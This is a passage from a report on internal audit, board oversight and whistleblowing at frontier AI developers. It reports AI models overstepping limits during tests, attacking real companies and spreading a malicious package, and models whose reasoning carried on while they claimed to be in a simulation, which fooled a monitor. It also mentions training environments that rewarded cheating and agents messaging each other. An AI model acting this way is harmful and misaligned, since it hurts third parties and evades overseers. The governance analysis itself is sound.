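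In April 2026, Anthropic used a similar gate for the environments in which it trains its models. It was producing environments faster than it could check them, and some rewarded cheating. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company froze changes for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, and let each flagged environment back into use only after its owners had fixed it and it had passed a new review. But human reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed automated flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer. An auditor could test for this by having someone else review a sample of dismissed flags.

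### The three lines model

The three lines model is a common way to divide responsibility for internal controls within a company. Managers and their teams form the first line, which runs the business and is responsible for the risks it creates. Risk and compliance specialists form the second line, which advises, monitors and challenges the first. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of the teams it checks and reports to the board. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, publishes the model and updated it in July 2026. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) describes the new version as keeping the core structure and adding more on accountability, independence and coordination.

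Applied to the release rule, the model might look like this.

| Line | Who, at an AI developer | Part in the release rule |
|---|---|---|
| First | Research, product and testing teams | Run the tests, file the report and wait for approval |
| Second | Risk, compliance and security staff | Write the procedure, challenge the report and monitor overrides |
| Third | Internal audit | Check whether the first two lines did this, and tell the board |

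The boundaries between the lines are less clear in practice. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, notes that a legal team belongs to the second line if it only advises, but to the first if it is responsible for compliance. The reviewer in the release rule is similarly hard to place, because someone who can block a release is making a management decision. That is acceptable as long as internal audit checks the reviewer as well, but it means that an internal auditor should never be the person who signs. *New lines*, by the Chartered IIA, the UK's professional body for internal auditors, calls it "impossible" to be independent of management while taking on management's responsibilities.

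A small developer may have too few people to fully separate internal audit from second-line work. The IIA's *Statements of Position* allow the head of internal audit to take on second-line work if there are safeguards for independence. Someone else, such as an outside firm, would then have to audit that work.

The model is popular, but the evidence that it works is thin. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organization followed it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk, and the bank failures of 2008 count against layered oversight. Critics also worry that the model gives a false sense of security, since each line may assume another has dealt with a problem. Another worry is that the second line sees only what the first chooses to show it. An AI company's risk staff could easily be in that position if they rely on researchers to explain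 what a test result means.

The evidence for internal audit by itself is somewhat better. Schuett cites studies that link it to stronger controls and to better prevention and detection of fraud. One survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinationals in Germany compared audited and unaudited business units in the same company, and found that managers of the audited units perceived a greater fall in risk. The survey was small and measured perceptions, so it isn't strong evidence for using the same arrangement in an AI laboratory.

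### The case for internal audit

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) makes the fullest case for the third line, internal audit. Part-time directors rely on executives for information about risk, and the executives may tell the directors what they want to hear. If a chief risk officer reports that a model is safe to release, internal audit can tell the board how far to trust that report. It might find, for instance, that the team that built the model also chose the tests.

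Schuett also expects internal auditors to notice when staff follow a safety framework only superficially. Pausing a release is expensive, so staff have a strong incentive to conclude that their safeguards are good enough. Internal auditors could attend the meetings where staff reach that conclusion, interview the people who disagreed and read the documents. An outside auditor could do this too, but would usually arrive months later.

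An internal auditor can follow a problem through the year, while an outside auditor examines the company at one point in time, often with restricted access. For example, an internal audit unit could have questioned Anthropic's mistaken answer about training pressure before it reached METR. Internal audit does duplicate some of the work of outside auditors, who are more independent, and too many uncoordinated reviews can exhaust staff and confuse a board. But overlap is useful when the risk is catastrophic, because one auditor may catch what another missed.

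A more serious objection is that internal audit serves management, which controls its budget and its staff's careers. Schuett accepts that senior managers often find informal ways to influence it, and therefore recommends outside assurance as a complement. Internal audit also can't give the public an independent opinion, because its reports normally stay inside the company.

The case of the American telecoms company WorldCom bears on both objections. In 2002 the company's internal audit team, led by Cynthia Cooper, uncovered billions of dollars of false accounting that the outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had missed. The chief financial officer, who was behind the fraud and was Cooper's boss, asked her to postpone the work. She carried on and went to the chair of the board's audit committee. The team probably wouldn't have succeeded without a determined leader and a way to bypass management.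 To depend less on the courage of its head of internal audit, a company should give the board control over that person's appointment, pay and dismissal.

A shortage of skills may be the bigger constraint in the short run, because few people understand both internal auditing and frontier AI. An internal auditor who can't tell a weak test from a strong one will mainly confirm that the paperwork exists. Schuett recommends hiring people from each field and training them in the other.

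### Scope, sourcing, frequency and access

Gomez and colleagues examine four decisions a developer has to make when setting up an internal audit function. They reason from professional standards and examples in other industries rather than trials at AI developers, so their ratings of cost and risk are informed judgements.

A developer first has to decide whether to audit its models, the systems around them, or its governance. Model audits check dangerous-capability tests and safeguards directly, but they need scarce experts, can delay a release, and go out of date quickly. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, stay current longer and can borrow methods from ordinary IT auditing. They can show whether the company would notice a successful attack on its safeguards, but not how often such attacks succeed. Governance audits cost the least and stay current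 longest, though Gomez and colleagues use Equifax to show how oversight that looks sound can fail to reflect the actual state of a company's technology. Outside evaluators already test the leading models, so systems and governance seem better places for a new internal audit unit to start.

The next decision is whether to use in-house staff or an outside firm. In-house staff know the company and can see its secrets without those secrets leaving the company, but outsiders may think they are not independent. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but it has to learn unfamiliar technology, needs wider access to secrets, and may also want to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixture, with an internal head of audit who brings in specialists for particular jobs. This takes more coordination, and both sides need to know who is responsible for each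 finding. The arrangement can change as a company grows. The British bank Monzo, for example, went from a fully outsourced function in 2018 to a mostly in-house one by 2024.

Audit frequency is harder to get right for AI companies than in most industries. High-risk areas normally get an audit once a year, but Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at about 110 days, so three releases could pass between audits. Auditing everything quarterly would take safety staff away from safety work. Gomez and colleagues suggest annual reviews of matters that change slowly, such as who may approve a release, and more frequent reviews where the risk changes quickly. After an unexpected incident, a rapid review of six to eight weeks can give limited assurance. Software can also check some controls continuously, for example by comparing every live model with the list of approvals, but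 the software itself then needs auditing.

Internal auditors are supposed to have access to everything they need, but model weights and attack methods are dangerous to share even within a company. Gomez and colleagues sort information into four types:

- Structural information, such as organization charts and board minutes, shows who is meant to decide what.
- Procedural information, such as test methods and system documentation, shows how a control is meant to work.
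- Operational information, such as interviews and incident records, shows what people actually do.
- Technical information, such as logs and weights, shows what the models and systems actually do.

An auditor limited to the first two types can judge only the design of a control. The recommended safeguards for technical information are secure rooms and limits on time and volume. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, this kind of restricted access to the written reasoning of two of its models. Internal auditors already work inside the company's security perimeter, so objections about theft and trade secrets are weaker for them than for outsiders.

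### What the rules require

The main rules differ in how much they prescribe and in who checks the result.

| Rule | What the company needs | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act, from 2028 | A framework that describes its internal governance practices | An outside auditor, every year |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Clear responsibility for managing systemic risk at every level | The EU's AI Office |
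| DSA, Article 41 | An independent compliance function | An outside auditor, every year |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary) | A management system for AI, including internal audits | A certification body, if the company wants a certificate |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, sections 302 and 404 | Controls over financial reporting that management evaluates | An outside auditor, at larger listed companies |

In Illinois, the auditor must examine the developer's internal controls closely and report on them, including whether the developer has put senior staff in charge of carrying out its framework and given them enough power to do so. An auditor can easily check whether the developer has named someone. To judge whether that person is empowered, the auditor could look at their budget, their access to the board, and what happened the last few times they said no. The auditor could also look at their bonus terms,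 since a safety officer whose bonus depends on releasing models on time is hardly empowered to delay a release.

The Act doesn't specify which controls a developer must have or how good they must be, so an auditor could describe a developer's controls as poor and still conclude that it had substantially complied. The Act also doesn't require management to assess its own controls first, which leaves the auditor to discover weaknesses that staff may already know about. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before 2028, which would be a good time for management to list the weaknesses in its controls.

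Commitment 8 of the EU Code of Practice closely resembles the three lines model. For systemic risk, it separates oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and it lists an internal audit function as one way to provide assurance. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers can choose the source and structure of that assurance. A developer could therefore satisfy the commitment with a strong audit unit or, less convincingly, with a small committee that reads summaries.

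Article 41 of the DSA is stricter about independence. A very large platform must have a compliance function that is separate from its operations and has enough authority and resources. The head of that function reports directly to the management body and can't be dismissed without its approval. The function also organizes the outside audit, so the auditor has a contact whose job is compliance. However, the function belongs to the second line, and the DSA doesn't require an internal audit unit to check it.

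ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organization. The organization assesses its risks, chooses controls, compares them with a list of 38 in an annex, and explains any it leaves out. It must also hold internal audits and management reviews at planned intervals. The standard sets no threshold for dangerous capabilities and prescribes no method of testing for them. A certificate is therefore evidence that a company manages AI risks in an orderly way, but only weak evidence that any particular model is safe.

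The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed weeks after WorldCom's fraud became public, has the most demanding rules on this list, though only for financial reporting. Under section 302, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must certify in each quarterly and annual report that they have evaluated the company's controls. They must also certify that they have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about significant deficiencies in the controls, and about any fraud by managers or by others with an important role in them. Executives must therefore volunteer information to the auditor about controls as well as results. Section 404 requires management to report each year on whether the controls are effective, and at larger companies the outside auditor must also give its own opinion.

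Research on these sections is mixed. Hollis Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues (2008) found that companies produced more reliable accounting figures after fixing reported weaknesses. Peter Iliev (2010) compared companies just above and just below the size at which section 404 first applied, and found that the section led to more cautious earnings reports but reduced the market value of small firms. Sarah Rice and David Weber (2012) found that, among companies that later had to correct their accounts because of weak controls, only a minority had reported the weakness at the time.

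The costs to small firms matter less for frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Rice and Weber's finding is more worrying, because the companies they studied had executives signing certifications and, in many cases, auditors testing the controls. AI controls are newer and have no agreed tests, so developers and auditors would probably miss an even larger share of weaknesses. Still, the Sarbanes-Oxley approach would improve on the Illinois one, because an executive who has to sign a statement about controls has a reason to ask whether anyone has tested them.

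### Named officers and sign-off at the leading developers

By 2025 the leading developers had procedures for reviewing releases, and some named the people responsible. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approved release decisions together with the chief executive and received reports of non-compliance. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed reports on capabilities and safeguards and made a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decided, and a board committee could review the decision. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 left approval to an unnamed corporate governance body.

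These controls are better than those most companies had a few years earlier, but they belong to the first and second lines. Using public information up to 2024, Schuett found no sign of an internal audit function at any frontier developer, although parent companies such as Alphabet had one for other risks. Developers often revise their frameworks, so an auditor should judge each release against the version in force when it came out.

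Publishing a committee's name doesn't show outsiders how it works. OpenAI's framework would read the same whether the chief executive ignored excellent advice from the company's advisory committee or the committee approved everything. An auditor would need the committee's recommendations, the final decisions and the reasons for any difference between them.

### The misconfigured cybersecurity tests at Anthropic

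In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during tests, in some cases months earlier. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside company, had built the test environments. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, they did have access.

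Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which models affected real systems during evaluations. In one, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

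Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection. Anthropic began looking on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. It searched 141,006 test runs and found the three incidents within a day or so. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the time it published hadn't noticed anything either.

A network check before each test should have caught this. A person or a simple script tries to reach an outside website from inside the test environment and cancels the test if the attempt succeeds. The check takes little effort, addresses the cause, and doesn't depend on how the model behaves. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed.

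Live monitoring should have been the second control. The runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, which would have given an alert monitor plenty of time to stop them. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Six of the 141,006 runs contained the three attacks. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of those six, and a 10% sample a 47% chance. Reviewing network logs would have been more productive, because an open connection can show up there even when the model does nothing wrong.

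In April, Anthropic had started a company-wide effort that moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It also set its own computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. By its own account, this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all." The controls were strongest on the systems Anthropic ran itself, but models without their usual safeguards were working in an environment that another company had built.

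An internal audit unit might have missed the gap too. Internal auditors plan their work from a list of known risks, and Gomez and colleagues include a sample list for a frontier developer. It covers outsiders misusing a model to launch cyberattacks, theft of the model's weights and tests failing to detect a dangerous ability, but not a test that itself causes an attack. The list is only an illustration, and few people were worried about this risk in 2025. An internal auditor could instead have asked for every place where a model runs without its normal safeguards, and who had checked each one.

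Anthropic's later work shows why a company needs more than one kind of monitor. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of several monitors on the transcripts. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but a monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack. The model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed. Anthropic had also accepted such statements at first. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed, and that their reasoning was biased towards carrying on.

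The first search had also missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, which it had asked to investigate. A much larger search, of about 481 million transcripts, found no other incidents as serious.

If an auditor had asked Anthropic in June 2026 for a signed list of every serious incident it knew of, the company could have truthfully omitted all four incidents because it did not yet know about them. Asking for records of network checks on each test environment would have revealed more, because either the checks would have found the open connection or the auditor would have learned that nobody was doing them.

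## Boards, oversight committees and whistleblowing channels

An internal auditor or safety researcher can find a serious problem and be ignored by a manager who doesn't want to hear about it. The board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and oversees management, is supposed to learn of such problems anyway, but it relies on executives for most of its information. Companies try to fix this with board committees that have their own sources, such as internal audit, and with channels that let staff report problems without going through their managers.

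### The powers of an oversight committee

AI companies have many councils and committees with "safety" in their names, but not all of them oversee management. For the purposes of an audit, an oversight committee is a group of directors that can:

- get information without going through management;
- hire and dismiss the auditor;
- receive the auditor's report directly;
- delay a release.

If the auditor in the running example starts asking what outside contractors have tested, a chief executive who controls the audit contract can choose a less curious auditor next year. If the report goes to the chief executive first, the directors may see only a summary that leaves out the contractor's 58% result. If the directors get the full report but can't delay the release, they can only object.

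An advisory ethics board usually has none of these powers. In 2022 the ethics board of Axon, the maker of Taser stun guns, voted 8 to 4 against a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a school shooting in Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools. Nine members resigned and the company paused the project, so the board had some influence, but only through public resignations. Google cancelled an outside AI ethics council in 2019, about a week after announcing it, because of protests over its membership.

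### The audit committee under Sarbanes-Oxley

The best-developed model is the audit committee that section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires at companies listed on US stock exchanges. Every member must be an independent director who takes no consulting or other fees from the company. The outside auditor reports directly to the committee, which appoints, pays and oversees it and resolves its disagreements with management. The committee must also set up a procedure for complaints about accounting and auditing, including anonymous ones from employees, and can hire its own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense.

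Section 301 doesn't let the committee stop the company from selling anything. The nearest equivalent is a securities rule requiring the committee to state whether it recommended including the audited accounts in the annual report.

The evidence that independent audit committees improve financial reporting is mixed. April Klein studied large US companies in the early 1990s and found fewer suspicious accounting adjustments where most of the audit committee was independent, but no clear further reduction where all of it was. In 2004 Lawrence Abbott and colleagues compared 88 companies that had corrected their accounts with 88 similar ones that hadn't, and found that companies with independent, active committees were less likely to have made corrections. Anup Agrawal and Sahiba Chadha made a similar comparison a year later and found no effect of independence, but companies in their sample that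 had an independent director with financial expertise were less likely to have corrected their accounts.

None of these studies was an experiment, so the pattern may arise because well-run companies both choose independent directors and keep accurate books. Enron's audit committee also looked excellent on paper, and its chair was an accounting professor who had been dean of Stanford's business school. Independence probably helps up to a point, but members also have to understand what they are reading. On an AI safety committee, at least one member should be able to ask why a test used weak prompts.

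The Illinois Act doesn't give this role to any committee. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the developer retains the auditor and receives the report, but the Act doesn't specify who acts for the developer. The chief executive could therefore choose the auditor and read the report first. Nothing requires the developer to show its directors the unredacted report.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

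On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board used the greatest power a board has over management, dismissing the chief executive, Sam Altman, but it acted on very poor information. It stated that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

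In a May 2024 podcast interview, Helen Toner, one of the three, said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had not told it he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it basically impossible for directors to know how well those processes worked. In October 2023, two executives had brought the board their own complaints about Altman, with screenshots.

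The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board, conducting dozens of interviews and examining more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary of March 2024, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require removal. It also found that the directors had acted without making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

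Altman has said he disagrees with Toner's recollection. Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, wrote that they found him highly forthcoming over six months of almost daily contact. They pointed out that ChatGPT began as a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. OpenAI has said that Altman's ownership of the fund was a temporary arrangement that gave him no financial interest.

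These replies answer some of Toner's complaints better than others. Nobody thought to warn the board about what looked like a minor release, which is understandable. The complaint about safety processes is more serious, but OpenAI published only a summary of the review, with no finding on whether the complaint was true. The finding about trust doesn't contradict Toner, since directors who believe a chief executive is misleading them will lose trust in him.

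Later accounts partly support both sides. The journalist Keach Hagey reported in 2025 that Altman had told the board that a joint OpenAI-Microsoft safety panel had approved three additions to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for the documents, she found that it had approved only one. Hagey also reported that, just after a six-hour board meeting, a director learned from an employee in a hallway that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval.

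Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had voted for Altman's dismissal. In October 2025 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The independent directors had asked him for a memo on Altman's conduct, and he had sent them 52 pages accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from his colleague Mira Murati, and Sutskever conceded that he had relied on second-hand knowledge and had not checked some claims with the people concerned. He had used a disappearing email because he feared that Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

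If these accounts are right, the directors learned important facts through a chance conversation and a secret memo. They also had good reason to test the memo before acting on it, as WilmerHale's criticism implies. A standing complaints channel and investigators who answered to the board might have helped the directors learn such facts and check them, because a routine inquiry would not have signalled that they were thinking of dismissing anyone.

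### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member, and made it independent of management that September. The committee's current powers come largely from the company's restructuring in October 2025. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a for-profit company that develops and sells the models, and the committee belongs to the nonprofit's board.

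The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records what OpenAI promised in return for the state not objecting to its restructuring. The committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models," even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract must give the committee an effective right of approval over the company's safety and security actions. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority. Delaware negotiated its own conditions, including advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

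The committee has used its power over releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, quotes trial testimony from the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had in practice delayed a model on many other occasions. OpenAI has not disclosed which models were involved or what worried the committee.

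The committee's access to information is weaker. Its chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and gets the board's regular materials, plus anything else the board receives on AI safety and security. But the chair won't learn of a bad test result this way if management hasn't told the company's directors. The memorandum also entitles the nonprofit to reasonable access to the company's staff and research, and lets the nonprofit's board decide what is reasonable if the two disagree. That could be a strong power, though most of the people deciding would also be directors of the company. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of OpenAI, only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors are not also on the company's board.

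The committee's two most independent members are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the nonprofit's board and the committee in September 2026. Delaware law gives directors a broad right to inspect the records of a company they serve. Kolter and Christiano are not directors of the company that builds the models, so they can't use this right to see its test logs.

There were warning signs in the months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but whether anyone told the committee about them is not public. According to Not For Private Gain, an OpenAI team noticed as early as May 2026 that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping it "was not required." The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and testing resumed three days later. OpenAI has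 said that the committee is overseeing the investigation. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are all part-time, has any staff of its own. The campaign has an interest in finding fault, but OpenAI could easily settle the question by publishing how many staff the committee has.

Christiano's appointment adds to the committee's technical expertise, which seems to matter on audit committees. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also urged outsiders to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results," not by who sits on their boards.

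The memorandum doesn't give the committee the power to hire or dismiss an outside auditor of OpenAI's safety practices. It requires the for-profit company to have a separate Audit & Risk Committee of independent directors. If OpenAI lists its shares, section 301 will require an audit committee to control the auditor of its accounts, but not an auditor of its safety framework.

The committee has, however, gained a role in outside evaluations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced agreements with four organizations. One of them, the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes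 about access or redactions directly to the committee. OpenAI still decides each request for more access and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Although this is an evaluation rather than an audit, an audit contract could include the same right to go directly to the committee.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic splits oversight between its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The Trust holds special shares that let it elect directors, and by April 2026 directors it had chosen made up a majority of the board. It also receives notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company. But Anthropic's 2023 description of the Trust gives it no direct power to stop a release. Under the same description, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees'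 consent, though the description doesn't state the required size.

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to send the board and the Trust their decision to release a model, with the report it was based on, before releasing it. That is better than the board learning of a release afterwards, but the information came from the two people who made the decision. The officer was Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who helps lead model development. Because the officer is part of management, the role can't replace an oversight committee. Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026, so an auditor would have to check which of these steps still apply.

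Google DeepMind's councils are also part of management. Its February 2025 framework named an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council among the bodies that might review a dangerous capability, and the September 2025 version dropped the names. Executives ran both. The councils may know far more about the models than any outside director, and can presumably delay a release, but they can't give Alphabet's board an independent view of management. In a 2025 shareholder settlement, Alphabet agreed to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance, but DeepMind's framework does not describe any role for it in model releases.

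The frameworks that Meta and xAI published in 2025 leave decisions to management and don't describe an independent committee that could block a release. Meta's Oversight Board rules on posts and accounts on its social networks and has no authority over AI models. Meta has an audit committee, as a listed company must, but Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors. xAI became part of Musk's SpaceX in February 2026, which makes it even less clear to outsiders which directors, if any, review its models.

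In the table, "undisclosed" means that the main public governance documents don't settle the point.

| Body | Information without management | Hires the safety auditor | Receives the auditor's report | Can delay a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit committee under section 301 | Staff complaints and its own advisers | Hires the auditor of the accounts | Yes, on the accounts | No |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Limited; outside evaluators can approach it | Undisclosed | Yes, in the Transluce pilot | Yes |
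| Anthropic's board | Directors' right to inspect records | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Yes, by overruling management |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Notice of some major actions | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Only through the directors it elects |
| Google DeepMind's councils | No, they are management | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Presumably, as managers |
| Meta and xAI | No independent safety committee described | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Management decides |

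None of the AI developers has publicly given an independent committee the power to hire and dismiss a safety auditor. A board could easily grant this power by resolution, and it will matter more once Illinois makes the audit compulsory.

### Whistleblowing channels in California and Illinois

A committee can ask only about what it has reason to suspect, so it also needs people inside the company to come forward. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners studied 1,921 cases of workplace fraud in 2024 and found that tips had exposed 43% of them, while outside audits had exposed 3%. More than half of the tips came from employees. Most of these cases were thefts from the employer, which employers want to discover, so tips may be less effective at exposing something that management wants to hide.

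The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the Illinois Act contain nearly identical whistleblower sections. California's has applied since January 2026, and Illinois's takes effect in January 2027. Both forbid a frontier developer from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting either a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk or a violation of that state's Act. The employee may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. In Illinois, the employee may also report to the state's emergency management agency.

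Large developers must also have an internal process for anonymous reports. They must update the whistleblower every month on the investigation and any action taken, which in practice requires a two-way messaging system that doesn't reveal the person's name. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors, except that a report must not be shared with anyone accused of wrongdoing in it.

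This process would have been a great improvement on the hallway conversation at OpenAI. But a report made just after one quarterly update could take three months to reach the directors, and a new model could be on sale before any of them read the report. The process also sends reports to officers, who are management, whereas under section 301 the audit committee sets up the complaints procedure. A developer could go further than the law requires by sending every serious report to its safety committee within a day or two.

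A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents are mostly events that cause death or injury, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer. A member of the safety testing team should qualify. But in the running example, the contractor is not an employee, and the research manager who hired the contractor may have no responsibility for safety incidents. The only two people who know about the 58% result might therefore have no right to use the anonymous process. The result would also have to indicate a serious danger or a violation, for instance because the developer's transparency report was misleading without it.

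Other employees keep their rights under each state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports to the government and to certain people inside the company. Contractors mostly have weaker protection. The EU's Whistleblower Directive also covers contractors and their staff, and the AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the Act.

Both states ban contracts that prevent protected reports. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign lifelong promises not to criticize the company. Those who refused stood to lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI later dropped the terms. The definition of a covered employee doesn't mention former staff, who are often the easiest people for an auditor to interview frankly.

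Enforcement is stronger in California than in Illinois. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Courts there can also award attorney's fees and order temporary relief, taking into account the chilling effect on other staff. The Illinois Act has none of these provisions and sets no penalty for retaliation, though employees can sue under the state's Whistleblower Act.

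### Telling the auditor

Neither state's AI whistleblower section lists the outside auditor among the people an employee may safely report to. In California, an employee who shows the auditor the contractor's log has no clear protection, even if emailing the same log to the attorney general would be protected.

Illinois may also protect such an employee through its Whistleblower Act, which the AI law amends. A new clause bars retaliation against any employee who discloses in good faith "any violation" of the AI law, and it doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure. The earlier clauses that protect reports of illegal or dangerous conduct do specify recipients, so a court could reasonably conclude that the legislature meant this one to cover disclosures to anyone, including auditors. The new clause doesn't cover disclosures about dangers that don't violate the AI law.

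An older clause also covers dangers. It protects reports to a supervisor in "an organization that has a contractual relationship with the employer," which seems to describe a senior member of the audit firm. But it appears to apply only if that person makes the employer aware of the disclosure, which a frightened employee would want to avoid. No court has applied either clause to an AI audit, and Illinois law may not help a researcher who works in San Francisco.

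The risk to staff is real. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, reported that neither the organization nor the exact information was publicly known. Korbak says he was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

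In an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee and others, the three researchers denied mishandling sensitive information. OpenAI called their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and said that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Outsiders can't judge who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. But even if the dismissals were justified, they could discourage other staff from speaking to outsiders. The researchers warned of such a "chilling" effect, Dent reported in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (2026).

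Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organizations and thought there probably shouldn't be one. That seems reasonable for outside groups in general, since a company can't keep secrets if each employee may choose whom to tell. The objection is much weaker for disclosures to a statutory auditor, because the law already entitles the auditor to the necessary material and the developer can bind the auditor to confidentiality. Adding "the third party conducting the audit" to the list of protected recipients would close most of the gap in both states.

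Even when staff can speak freely, the contract may limit what the auditor does with their answers. Apollo Research, another of OpenAI's four outside assessors, can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these terms, which also let Apollo disclose that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how that limited its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the report and pushes the assessor to look for documents. But it also gives the company some control over the kind of evidence that management is most likely to hold back, so an auditor with similar terms should at least be free to give the board's committee a full account of what employees said.

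## When developer and deployer each hold part of the information

An auditor with full access to one company can still miss a problem if another company holds the rest of the evidence. Suppose a vendor sells a hiring tool that scores CVs from 0 to 100. The vendor, as developer, knows the model, the training data and the test results. The employer that buys the tool, as deployer, knows who applied, which settings it chose and whom it interviewed.

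In one year, 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply to this employer. Of these, 490 women and 510 men score above the median, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.96. But the employer interviews only people who score 80 or more, and 60 women and 100 men do, so the ratio at that cutoff is 0.6. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The vendor's unpublished tests show that the ratio is low because the tool rarely gives anyone with a career gap a score above 80.

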